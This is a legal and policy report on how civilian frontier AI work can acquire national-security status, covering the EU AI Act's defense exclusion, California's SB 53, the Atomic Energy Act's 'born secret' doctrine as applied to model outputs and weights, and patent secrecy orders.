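# Routes for moving civilian frontier AI work into national-security status

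## What it means to give AI work national-security status

Private companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models in the United States, mostly as civilian business. Work has national-security status when law or practice treats it as defense or intelligence activity. The federal government can give AI work some form of this status by buying the product, sponsoring the research, imposing secrecy, bringing in people who hold security clearances, moving projects into government laboratories, restricting exports, or compelling a company to produce. This report calls each of these legal or institutional mechanisms a route. Most of the routes are older than the technology. Congress passed the first nuclear secrecy statute in 1946 and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense, in 1950.

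National-security status is rarely all or nothing. A company with a Pentagon contract can remain an ordinary software vendor in nearly every legal respect, and a company with no government customers may still need a license to export its product.

### From training run to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators need a more precise test and have mostly settled on the computing power used in training. California's frontier-model statute, SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra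 duties.

The work runs over many months. A developer reserves chips and tries out ideas in small experiments, then starts a large pre-training run, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. The run produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever holds them can run it. Further training makes the model follow instructions or specialize in some kind of task. Staff and outside evaluators test it for dangerous abilities. The developer can then release the model in several ways. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a public chatbot, access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, and a copy installed on the customer's own machines. The last is the most useful to a defense agency, which may not want to send its questions to machines outside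 its control.

Government can get involved at any of these points. Before training starts, it can fund the computing or ask to be told about it. The EU already requires a developer that can foresee crossing the 10²⁵ threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training is complete. During training, an agency can supply data or engineers with security clearances. Between training and release, it can test the model. California's law allows for this because giving a model to a third party primarily for evaluation does not count as deploying it, and so does not trigger the duty to publish a report. After release, an agency can buy the model for its own use.

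How much an agency affects civilian AI work depends largely on when it gets involved. An agency that buys access to a finished model has no influence on how the developer trained it. If the agency helps shape the pre-training run, it may change a model that civilians also use, and any secrecy it requires applies to the core of the company's work.

### Customer, secrecy, control, exemption

People who speak of AI being "militarized" or "nationalized" often run together four different changes.

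In the mildest sense, the government becomes a customer. A purchase binds only the buyer and the seller, and only to the terms they signed. Most federal buying follows detailed procurement rules, though some defense work goes through Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of those rules. A developer that earns a large share of its revenue from one department will listen to that department, even if its legal position hasn't changed.

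Information becomes classified when an authorized official decides that disclosing it would damage national security. The official marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how grave the damage would be, and only people with the right clearance and a need to know may then see it. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A model that a company trained with its own money on its own data ordinarily meets none of these conditions. Separate statutes cover nuclear information and patent applications, and they give the government more power to impose secrecy on private work.

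Export controls apply to the technology itself, whoever buys it. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether an export needs a license under the EAR depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List and are stricter, requiring approval for almost any destination. Under both sets of rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. For an AI laboratory with international staff, this rule may matter more than the restrictions on shipments abroad. Controlled technology does not have to be secret, and a company can usually keep selling it openly within the United States.

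The remaining change is exemption, in which a rule written for civilian technology stops applying to work because that work serves defense or intelligence. Exemption is the least visible of the four changes. A contract usually leaves a public record, and an export rule appears in the Federal Register, but a developer that concludes it does not have to file a report may simply not file it.

A government purchase does not by itself change a model's classification, its export-control status, or its developer's civilian obligations. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to the public, and the Army buys ten thousand subscriptions so that its staff can summarize regulations and draft letters. Nobody has classified the model, and a student can use the same one at home. Its position under the EAR and ITAR has not changed, since neither depends on whether the Army has a subscription. The developer still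 has all its civilian obligations.

Suppose an intelligence agency has the developer copy the same weights onto a classified network. The documents, questions and answers on that network are secret, and the engineers who maintain the installation need clearances, but the public still uses the same weights through the website. If the agency then trains its copy further on secret files, the new weights will probably need the same protection as the files, because models can reproduce parts of their training data. That secrecy would still cover only the agency's copy, not the commercial model. Separately, the Commerce Department could require a license to export the weights even if no agency had ever bought anything from the developer.

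Buying AI services does not by itself give the government control over them. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resisting Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon would not have needed to apply that pressure if buying the services had given it control.

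### How a developer comes to be exempt

Legislators can tie an exemption to the user's identity, the purpose of the work, the stage of development, or the terms of a contract. This choice determines who can trigger the exemption. If the test is identity, everything a defense ministry does is exempt, including its payroll software. Under a purpose test, a private contractor can be exempt, and a ministry may not be.

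The EU defines its national-security exclusion by purpose. The exclusion matters to American companies because the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a model or system on the European market, wherever the provider is based. The Act's *Article 2* sets the law's scope, and paragraph 3 contains the exclusion, which has three parts. The first keeps the Act from applying to areas outside EU law and preserves the member states' powers over national security. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity supplying or using them. The third excludes systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. Legislators have since amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this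 one.

Two phrases in the second part are in tension. "In so far" suggests that the exclusion can cover only part of a system's life, while "exclusively" suggests that any civilian purpose rules it out. The two are consistent if the exclusion applies to individual acts of supply or use, each of which must have no purpose other than defense or national security. If a company sells one system to hospitals and to an army, the Act covers the sale, because the system was not placed on the market exclusively for defense, but not the army's own use, which is exclusively military.

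Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, which addresses the mixed cases, supports this reading. Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law. They guide interpretation but cannot override the articles.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and use for defense or national security only | No | Nobody, under this Act |
| Supply for defense, followed by civilian or police use, even temporary | Yes, to the new use | The body making the new use, unless the system already complies |
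| Supply for defense and civilian purposes together | Yes | The provider |
| Supply for civilian purposes, followed by military use | Not to the military use | The provider, for its civilian supply |

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* take the same view and give examples. A company that offers a facial-recognition system for both police work and national security must comply with the Act. The Act does not apply to a private operator that uses such a system to gather intelligence on an intelligence agency's instructions. It does apply to Europol and the border agency Frontex, because police work and public security are not national security in the Act's sense.

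That last distinction is hard to apply. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) points out that EU law defines national security and public security by reference to much the same interests and threats, including terrorism. The Court of Justice separates them by how serious and specific the threat is, which a developer cannot know when it puts a system on the market.

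Vogiatzoglou also argued that the exclusion conflicts with the court's own case law. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on the retention of communications data, the court confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. Once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. The exclusion in Article 2(3) makes no such distinction and applies "regardless of the type of entity". The objection is serious but may not succeed, because the 2020 case interpreted older legislation with different wording. In the AI Act, the legislators expressly decided how far the exclusion should reach, and a court would need a reason in the treaties or the Charter of Fundamental Rights to narrow it. She also argued, on stronger grounds, that data protection law still applies where private companies collected the personal data that a security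 system processes, whether or not the AI Act applies.

Vogiatzoglou was less convincing when she concluded that suppliers to both markets will have to build at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. Recital 24 lets a company sell a single compliant system to everybody, including armed forces. The company needs a second version only if the defense customer wants something that the Act forbids or makes too costly. She herself doubted that it would pay to build systems only for national security in order to escape the Act.

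Critics worry more about AI moving in the other direction, from military to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights network EDRi told Besliu that checking a military system when it enters civilian use is too late, because by then regulators cannot fully reconstruct how the developer collected the data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that military AI is already governed, since defense procurement and certification standards are in effect mandatory. Both can be right, because defense standards may be strict about reliability but have little bearing on whether the training data were lawful or representative, which the civilian rules require. The EU also has no single institution that follows systems from its defense research fund after the projects end, so a change of use could easily go unnoticed.

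### Systems and models

The exclusion in the EU AI Act covers "AI systems", but frontier developers are primarily providers of general-purpose models. Under *Recital 97*, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Act separately requires model providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The European Commission said it could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

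It is unclear whether defense work frees a model provider from any obligations, but the wording suggests it does not. Paragraph 1 of Article 2 names models alongside systems, as do paragraph 6, which exempts tools made solely for scientific research, and paragraph 8, which exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Because the drafters included models in those two exemptions, they probably left them out of the defense exemption on purpose. At the least, a court would need some reason to add them. Recital 97 supports this reading. It provides that the rules for models should also apply when a model forms part of a system, and that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

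A provider's best reply rests on the first part of paragraph 3, which is about the regulation as a whole and therefore covers models too. Suppose a European government commissions a model for its intelligence service. The provider could argue that a duty to give technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request interferes with a power that the treaties reserve to member states. Exempting a targeting system but regulating the model inside it would also be strange. But a private developer is not a member state, even if it works for one, and the Court of Justice has held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because it serves national security. The European Commission quotes that passage in its guidelines on prohibited practices.

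For most frontier developers the dispute hardly arises, because they already sell their models in Europe. A developer takes on the duties when it places a model on the market there, and a later contract with a defense ministry does not remove them. The European Commission's model guidelines go further, treating all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life. On that view, if a developer retrains its commercial model to refuse fewer military requests, the military version is still the same model, and the duty to assess risks continuously would seem to extend to it. A ministry that does the retraining itself would probably not become a provider. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a modifier becomes a provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which few modifications do.

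At the other extreme, a model that an American company supplies only to American agencies, and that is not used in Europe, needs no exemption because the Act does not apply to it. The remaining case is a model built solely for a European defense or intelligence customer. While the model is still a prototype, its developer might rely on paragraph 8, which does mention models. After delivery, the Act's text favors applying the duties, though the treaties give the customer a respectable argument against it. The exemptions chapter in the Commission's model guidelines does not help, because it concerns open-source releases. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

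### California's contract clause

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

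The statute has no general exemption for defense or intelligence work. Section 5(d) of the text that AGORA reproduces has a narrower exception for federal contracts. If a frontier developer has signed a contract with a federal body, the act gives way to that contract, but only "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with it. The next subsection makes the act inapplicable where federal law preempts it.

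"To the extent" means that the rest of the act still applies. "Strictly" presumably means that obeying both the statute and the contract must be impossible, not merely inconvenient, though courts may read it differently. If a contract forbids a developer to reveal that it has built a version for an intelligence agency, publishing a deployment report on that version would break the contract, so the developer would not have to publish one. It would still have to publish a report on its next public model and disclose incidents involving the models it sells to everyone else.

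Other provisions make a strict conflict less likely. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect national security or comply with federal law. It must then describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the full version for five years. The developer can therefore often meet both sets of requirements by publishing a redacted document. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency lawfully uses a model in an offensive cyber operation, the developer need not treat the resulting damage as a catastrophic risk under its framework. This exclusion depends on who is acting and whether the act is lawful, and it doesn't require a contract.

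The parties who benefit from the contract clause also write the terms that trigger it. If an agency and a developer would both prefer silence, they can agree on a confidentiality term, and the state duty no longer applies to whatever that term covers. The clause does not require the agency to show that secrecy is necessary, or even that the contract concerns national security, so a contract with the Department of Agriculture would qualify. In Europe, the two parties could not make this arrangement for a system already on general sale, because a system with civilian customers does not meet the "exclusively" requirement.

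The wording also refers only to a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. This limit may matter in practice because defense agencies often obtain software through a larger contractor or a cloud company, and the developer's contract is then with that intermediary. On a literal reading, a secrecy term in such a subcontract would not displace any state requirement, and the developer would have to rely on redaction or on a claim that federal law preempts the state's.

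## Nuclear secrecy law and AI models

Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain nuclear data are secret as soon as anyone produces them, even a person who has never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Other private technical work normally becomes secret only after somebody acts, for example by signing a contract with a secrecy clause or ordering an inventor to keep quiet. If a commercial model produced nuclear data of this kind, part of its developer's work might acquire national-security status even if no agency had bought, funded or requested anything.

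### Restricted Data

The Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, was entirely secret, and in 1946 Congress had to decide how much of that secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. The Senate committee dropped that distinction after news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that legislators also had trouble deciding where the science ended and the technology began. They instead created a single category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 law and gave private companies access to some of this information to build reactors, but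 it kept the category almost unchanged.

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The definition leaves out data that the government has declassified, but it has no exception for data that a private person worked out alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine, though the Act uses neither phrase.

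Officials decide only what Restricted Data to release, whereas with ordinary classified information they also decide what to classify. The 1946 Act allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. The 1954 Act relaxed the test to "undue risk", which leaves more room for judgment. The Energy Department now makes these decisions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, it reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and the public can propose topics for release. A leak does not automatically declassify information, so text that a model learned from an open web page may still be Restricted Data.

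The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* creates two offenses that require different mental states. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Anyone who does so with "reason to believe" it will be used that way faces up to ten years and a fine of up to $50,000. Acquiring the data with hostile intent also carries a possible life sentence. A lesser offense, which requires no hostile purpose and carries a fine of up to $12,500, applies to insiders such as employees of nuclear licensees.

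Possessing Restricted Data is not in itself an offense. Energy Department officials told the House committee in 1980 that they could neither punish private citizens for holding it nor make them submit it for review. The government's main tool against an outsider is therefore a court order. The U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* section lets the attorney general ask a court to stop anyone who has violated the Act or is "about to".

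The Energy Department has also limited its own use of the doctrine. Only the secretary or deputy secretary may determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and only in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities* section then requires the department to announce the determination in the Federal Register, though the notice need not reveal any details. The first such determination, in June 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes.

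This rule is hard to reconcile with the Act. Quist argues that officials cannot make information Restricted Data, because the statute has already done so, and can only release it. If the rule and the Act conflicted, a court would have to follow the Act. But if the department acted against a company before the secretary had ruled, the company could fairly complain that it had no warning.

For three decades the government rarely needed to enforce the law against outsiders, because outsiders did as it asked. In 1950, at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the late 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium enrichment. The commission also signed unpaid contracts with private firms simply to gain a legal basis for controlling what they disclosed.

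### *United States v. The Progressive*

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and read public sources. The government never argued that he had seen classified material. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and gave the public a false sense of security.

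The magazine sent a copy to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. Officials later offered to cut and rewrite the sensitive passages, but the magazine refused. The Justice Department obtained a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

The magazine's lawyers argued that the information was already public. They also pointed out that the Act forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data but does not mention publication, and that a citizen cannot know what the government has declassified. The government replied that it did not matter whether individual facts were public, because much of the article was new and the danger lay in setting out "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". It argued that the Act also covered Morland's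 original work, because Congress had made such information secret from the moment it was created.

Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster, and it contained concepts that he could not find in public sources. He held that the statute was neither vague nor too broad, which comes close to accepting the doctrine that information can be born secret, though he did not rule expressly on that question.

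Warren also had to consider the First Amendment. American courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. Warren found that the article met this test and compared publishing it to publishing troop movements in wartime. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which he considered mainly historical. The government also stressed that the Atomic Energy Act authorized injunctions, whereas the government had no such statute to rely on in 1971.

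A higher court might well have disagreed, since helping another country avoid some mistakes in a weapons program that would still take years is hardly immediate damage. But no higher court ruled on the question. In August 1979 Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, sent several newspapers and members of Congress a letter containing substantially the same information. The government obtained a second restraining order on 15 September, against a student newspaper in Berkeley. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which neither order covered, printed the letter. The Justice Department gave up on 17 September, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal two weeks later in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

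In a September 1980 settlement, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record, but his opinion does not bind other courts.

The Energy Department told Congress that the Act had worked, because two judges had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that it had not kept the information secret. He asked whether the department really relied on the threat of the law rather than the law itself, and Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, said that this "may very well be true". The same threat might carry more weight with a frontier developer, because a company that sells to federal agencies has much more to lose than a small magazine if it ignores a call from the general counsel.

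### Outputs and weights as Restricted Data

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson apply the Atomic Energy Act to language models. They argue that the Act covers nuclear weapons data whatever their source, and that *The Progressive* shows a new combination of public facts can qualify. Because language models routinely combine public facts, a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be Restricted Data even if every fact came from an open source. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would agree.

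Zhang and Henderson also argue that if nuclear information is embedded in a model's weights and the public can retrieve it, the weights may have been secret from the moment of training. They allow that this might apply only to the weights responsible for the information. In practice, that limit would help developers little, since they have no reliable way to find and remove those weights.

The argument about outputs is strong on the definition alone, because the phrase "all data concerning" the design of atomic weapons is broad and does not require a human author. Showing that the developer has committed an offense is harder.

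#### Intent

No ordinary developer wants to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would have to rely on "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own warnings could be used against it. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that frontier models were substantially closer to posing real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson also note that Warren largely assumed the publisher's state of mind once he had found the information dangerous.

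A general warning about future models is weak evidence that a developer had reason to believe anything about a particular answer. Treating it as strong evidence would also put companies that look for the danger at a disadvantage to those that don't. The government can establish knowledge more simply by telling the developer. After the telephone call of 1 March 1979, *The Progressive* could no longer claim to be unaware that the government thought publication harmful. A letter from the secretary of energy identifying a model's outputs as Restricted Data would put a developer in the same position and satisfy the department's rule on private information.

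#### Closed and open weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can filter what the model tells users. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if the filter works, perhaps only the outputs are secret and not the model. The rule on possession also favors the developer, which may hold Restricted Data as long as it does not communicate them in a way the Act forbids. But filters can fail, and a developer that knew its filter regularly failed on nuclear questions would be in a worse legal position.

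Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model without its filters and nobody can recall the copies, so an injunction would have to come before release. *The Progressive* shows that even then, the order could become pointless if a second developer released a similar model.

The law is least clear for a model that does not contain a secret but could work it out. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified the result. Nobody suggested that Phillips or his physics textbooks had been Restricted Data before he did the work. By the same reasoning, weights that enable a model to derive a design do not incorporate that design, and the secret exists only once the model produces it. Zhang and Henderson raise this question about systems that can carry out scientific research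 with tools, but do not settle it. The question matters more now because they wrote of models approaching the ability of an undergraduate physicist, and frontier models have since passed that level.

A court could reject this distinction, because people who download the model get the design either way. But if the ability to derive Restricted Data were enough to make weights secret, any good enough general scientific model would be secret, even one whose developer had removed every nuclear document from its training data. Congress gave no sign in 1954 that it wanted the Act to apply that broadly.

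#### The First Amendment

Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, whereas weights are instructions to a machine, and people do not use them to express ideas to one another. If they are right, the government could stop the release of a model more easily than the publication of a magazine article.

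The government would want to stop the release because of what the model could tell people, which may raise a First Amendment problem. Mark and Scher themselves think the First Amendment probably protects model outputs as an extension of the user's speech, and that safety rules aimed at dangerous text may count as restrictions on content. Courts uphold such restrictions only when they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Keeping working bomb designs out of circulation would almost certainly be a compelling interest. Narrow tailoring is harder to show, because blocking a general-purpose model would also block its other uses, almost none of which concern nuclear weapons.

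Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Act may override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, because it has no clause preserving them. Their example is SB 1047, a failed 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons. The warning is most persuasive for state rules that restrict information. It is less persuasive for rules that require developers to assess risks or pay for harm, because those rules don't control what anyone may disclose.

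### Classified nuclear testing of Claude

A developer without cleared staff cannot easily tell whether its model produces Restricted Data. Models give both right and wrong answers, and the people who can tell them apart are not allowed to say which are right. Federal rules forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature. In *The Progressive*, however, the government filed an affidavit in which the secretary of defense confirmed that Morland had the basic principles right. Scientists at the nuclear laboratories complained that the lawsuit itself had disclosed a secret.

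One solution is to bring the model to people with clearances. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude since April. Its specialists red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to get it to give dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later added the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

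Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Claude had produced anything the Energy Department regarded as secret. The testing did not stop Anthropic from selling the models to the public.

During the pilot, the White House assigned such testing to the whole Energy Department. President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, issued in October 2024, gave the department 120 days to seek a capability for rapid, systematic tests of nuclear and radiological risks from AI models. It called for infrastructure that could run classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. Axios noted at the time that it was unclear whether these partnerships would survive the change of administration. An executive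 order of June 2026 provided for a different kind of classified threshold, based on models' cyber capabilities.

Zhang and Henderson worry that informal talks with the government may work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller developers, which will reach the same capabilities later. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process open to every developer. But a public threshold would have to be somewhat vague, because a precise list of the answers a model must not give would reveal what is secret.

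### A secrecy law for AI research

The existing Atomic Energy Act cannot make dangerous AI research itself secret, though people who want such secrecy often cite the Act as the precedent. The Act covers data about atomic weapons, special nuclear material and nuclear energy, and a new training method is none of these, however dangerous the resulting model may be. The president could not easily impose secrecy by order, because ordinary classification does not cover independent private research. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, partly because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency takes on a question of such importance.

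The new law would then have to survive the First Amendment. Mark and Scher argue that using it to stop a researcher from publishing would be a classic prior restraint, and that the government would have to prove the direct, immediate and irreparable harm Stewart described. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well established when Warren ruled in 1979. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI's destructive power had not been comparably demonstrated, and that a law based on speculative risks, even existential ones, lacked clear precedent. Their objection would weaken if evidence of serious harm accumulated, but the government would still have to tie that harm to the particular paper it wanted to suppress.

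Differences between the two fields also weaken the nuclear precedent. In 1946 Congress extended secrecy for a government project that was already secret, and few people outside it had the relevant knowledge. AI research is spread across companies and universities in many countries, and much of it has been public for years.

Secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. In 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to withhold papers on nuclear fission to avoid helping Germany. Quist thinks at least one of the withheld results might have changed the course of the German program. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading names in the field had vanished from American and British journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

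Congress would also have to decide which AI research to make secret, as McMahon's committee had to do for nuclear research in 1946. A law covering all AI research would make ordinary university teaching and commercial software development secret, while a narrower law would require Congress to specify in advance which ideas lead to dangerous models. The 1946 committee could not find a workable line between basic science and technical information, even though its field was much smaller.

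## Patent secrecy and cryptography controls, 1951 to 2000

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventions in any field, but only after the inventor applies for a patent. A patent normally gives the inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing a full description of the invention. Under the Act, the government can withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to describe the invention to anyone. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, obtained such orders against two cryptographic devices invented by outsiders. The government lifted both orders within six months, but the wider dispute over who could publish and export encryption lasted until 2000.

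### How a secrecy order works

The power to order patent secrecy began as a wartime measure in 1917, and Congress revived it in 1940. By 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime authority and release the inventions then under secrecy orders, so Congress wrote a peacetime version.

When an inventor files a patent application, screeners at the Patent and Trademark Office check it against a list of sensitive technologies that the defense agencies supply. The current list is secret, so inventors cannot look up whether it covers machine learning. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, found that the latest readable version dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators alongside chemical warfare agents.

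Defense agencies then review the applications that match. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The office can point out that the invention is already public, but it cannot refuse to issue the order. It confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that it will neither publish the application nor grant the patent while the order is in force. In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, sent 4,829 for review and issued 243 orders, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

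The patent office described three types of secrecy order in the Federal Register (2025). One applies to export-controlled data, another requires the applicant to treat classified technical data in the application like any other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Under the Invention Secrecy Act as passed in 1951, anyone who willfully discloses an invention under order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office can also treat the application as abandoned. Withdrawing the application does not lift the order, because the order applies to the invention itself.

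A secrecy order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it annually for as long as it thinks the national interest requires. The Act suspended this annual review during a national emergency, and because of the emergency President Truman declared in 1950, orders stayed in force without review until March 1979. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the secrecy order on the manufacturer's patent application stayed in place until 1975.

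An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift a secrecy order and then appeal to the secretary of commerce. Nestor thinks a petition is unlikely to succeed, since applicants may not know why the government chose their invention. However, only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the government lifted the order before the secretary had to decide.

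The Act also entitles inventors to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. They can file a claim once the patent office tells them that it would have granted a patent without the order, and can sue if the agency offers too little. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested. Defense agencies also paid nothing for an unused invention if the government was the only likely customer. Large companies could do better. International Telephone and Telegraph settled a claim over a radar invention for $1 million plus license fees, though most such money was for patent infringement rather than secrecy.

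An inventor under a secrecy order has to prove what the invention would have earned, even though the order forbids showing it to buyers. David Pelton Moore, who had developed a rubber-based explosive, applied for a patent in 1955 while trying to persuade the United Mine Workers to finance production. In March 1956 he received a secrecy order that barred him from explaining the material to anyone who did not already know about it. The union lost interest. The order lapsed after about a year, and Moore never found out which agency had requested it.

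### Government inventions and "John Doe" orders

Most secrecy orders cover inventions by government employees and contractors. The Act makes these orders easier to obtain. If the government has a property interest in an invention, the agency with that interest need only conclude that disclosure *might* harm national security, whereas for a purely private invention an agency must conclude that it *would*. Of the 243 orders in fiscal 1979, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings. Those orders changed little for the inventors, whose employers or contracts already required secrecy.

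Officials call a secrecy order on a private invention a "John Doe" order. It can cover work that the government did not fund and that presidents cannot classify by executive order. The line between private inventions and those in which the government has a property interest is unclear. At the 1951 hearings, a lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether a nonexclusive right under a research contract would count as a property interest, and in 1980 the House committee reported that neither Congress nor the courts had answered the question. If a frontier developer accepts federal research money, the government might therefore be able to impose secrecy on the resulting patent applications under the easier test that applies when it has such an interest.

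The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, has collected the Patent Office's figures for years. It reported 5,002 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2007 in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007) and 5,792 at the end of fiscal 2018 in *Invention Secrecy 2018* (2018). Gizmodo reported 5,520 for 2014. The group's table *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the official counts through fiscal 2024. The 2025 figures come from two secondary sources, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* and the video *Your patent sucks*. They are consistent with the official series, because the 2024 total plus 102 new orders, minus 30 that ended, equals the 2025 total of 6,543.

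| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,002 | – | 53 |
| 2014 | 5,520 | – | – |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 |

The total number of orders in force is a poor measure of current activity, because agencies keep renewing old ones. New orders jumped to 356 in 2024, but none went to a private inventor, and the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of them. The NSA sponsored two, its only new orders in five years. Judging by these figures, the Act is used mainly to handle patents on military research, though a couple of dozen private inventors also receive orders in a typical year.

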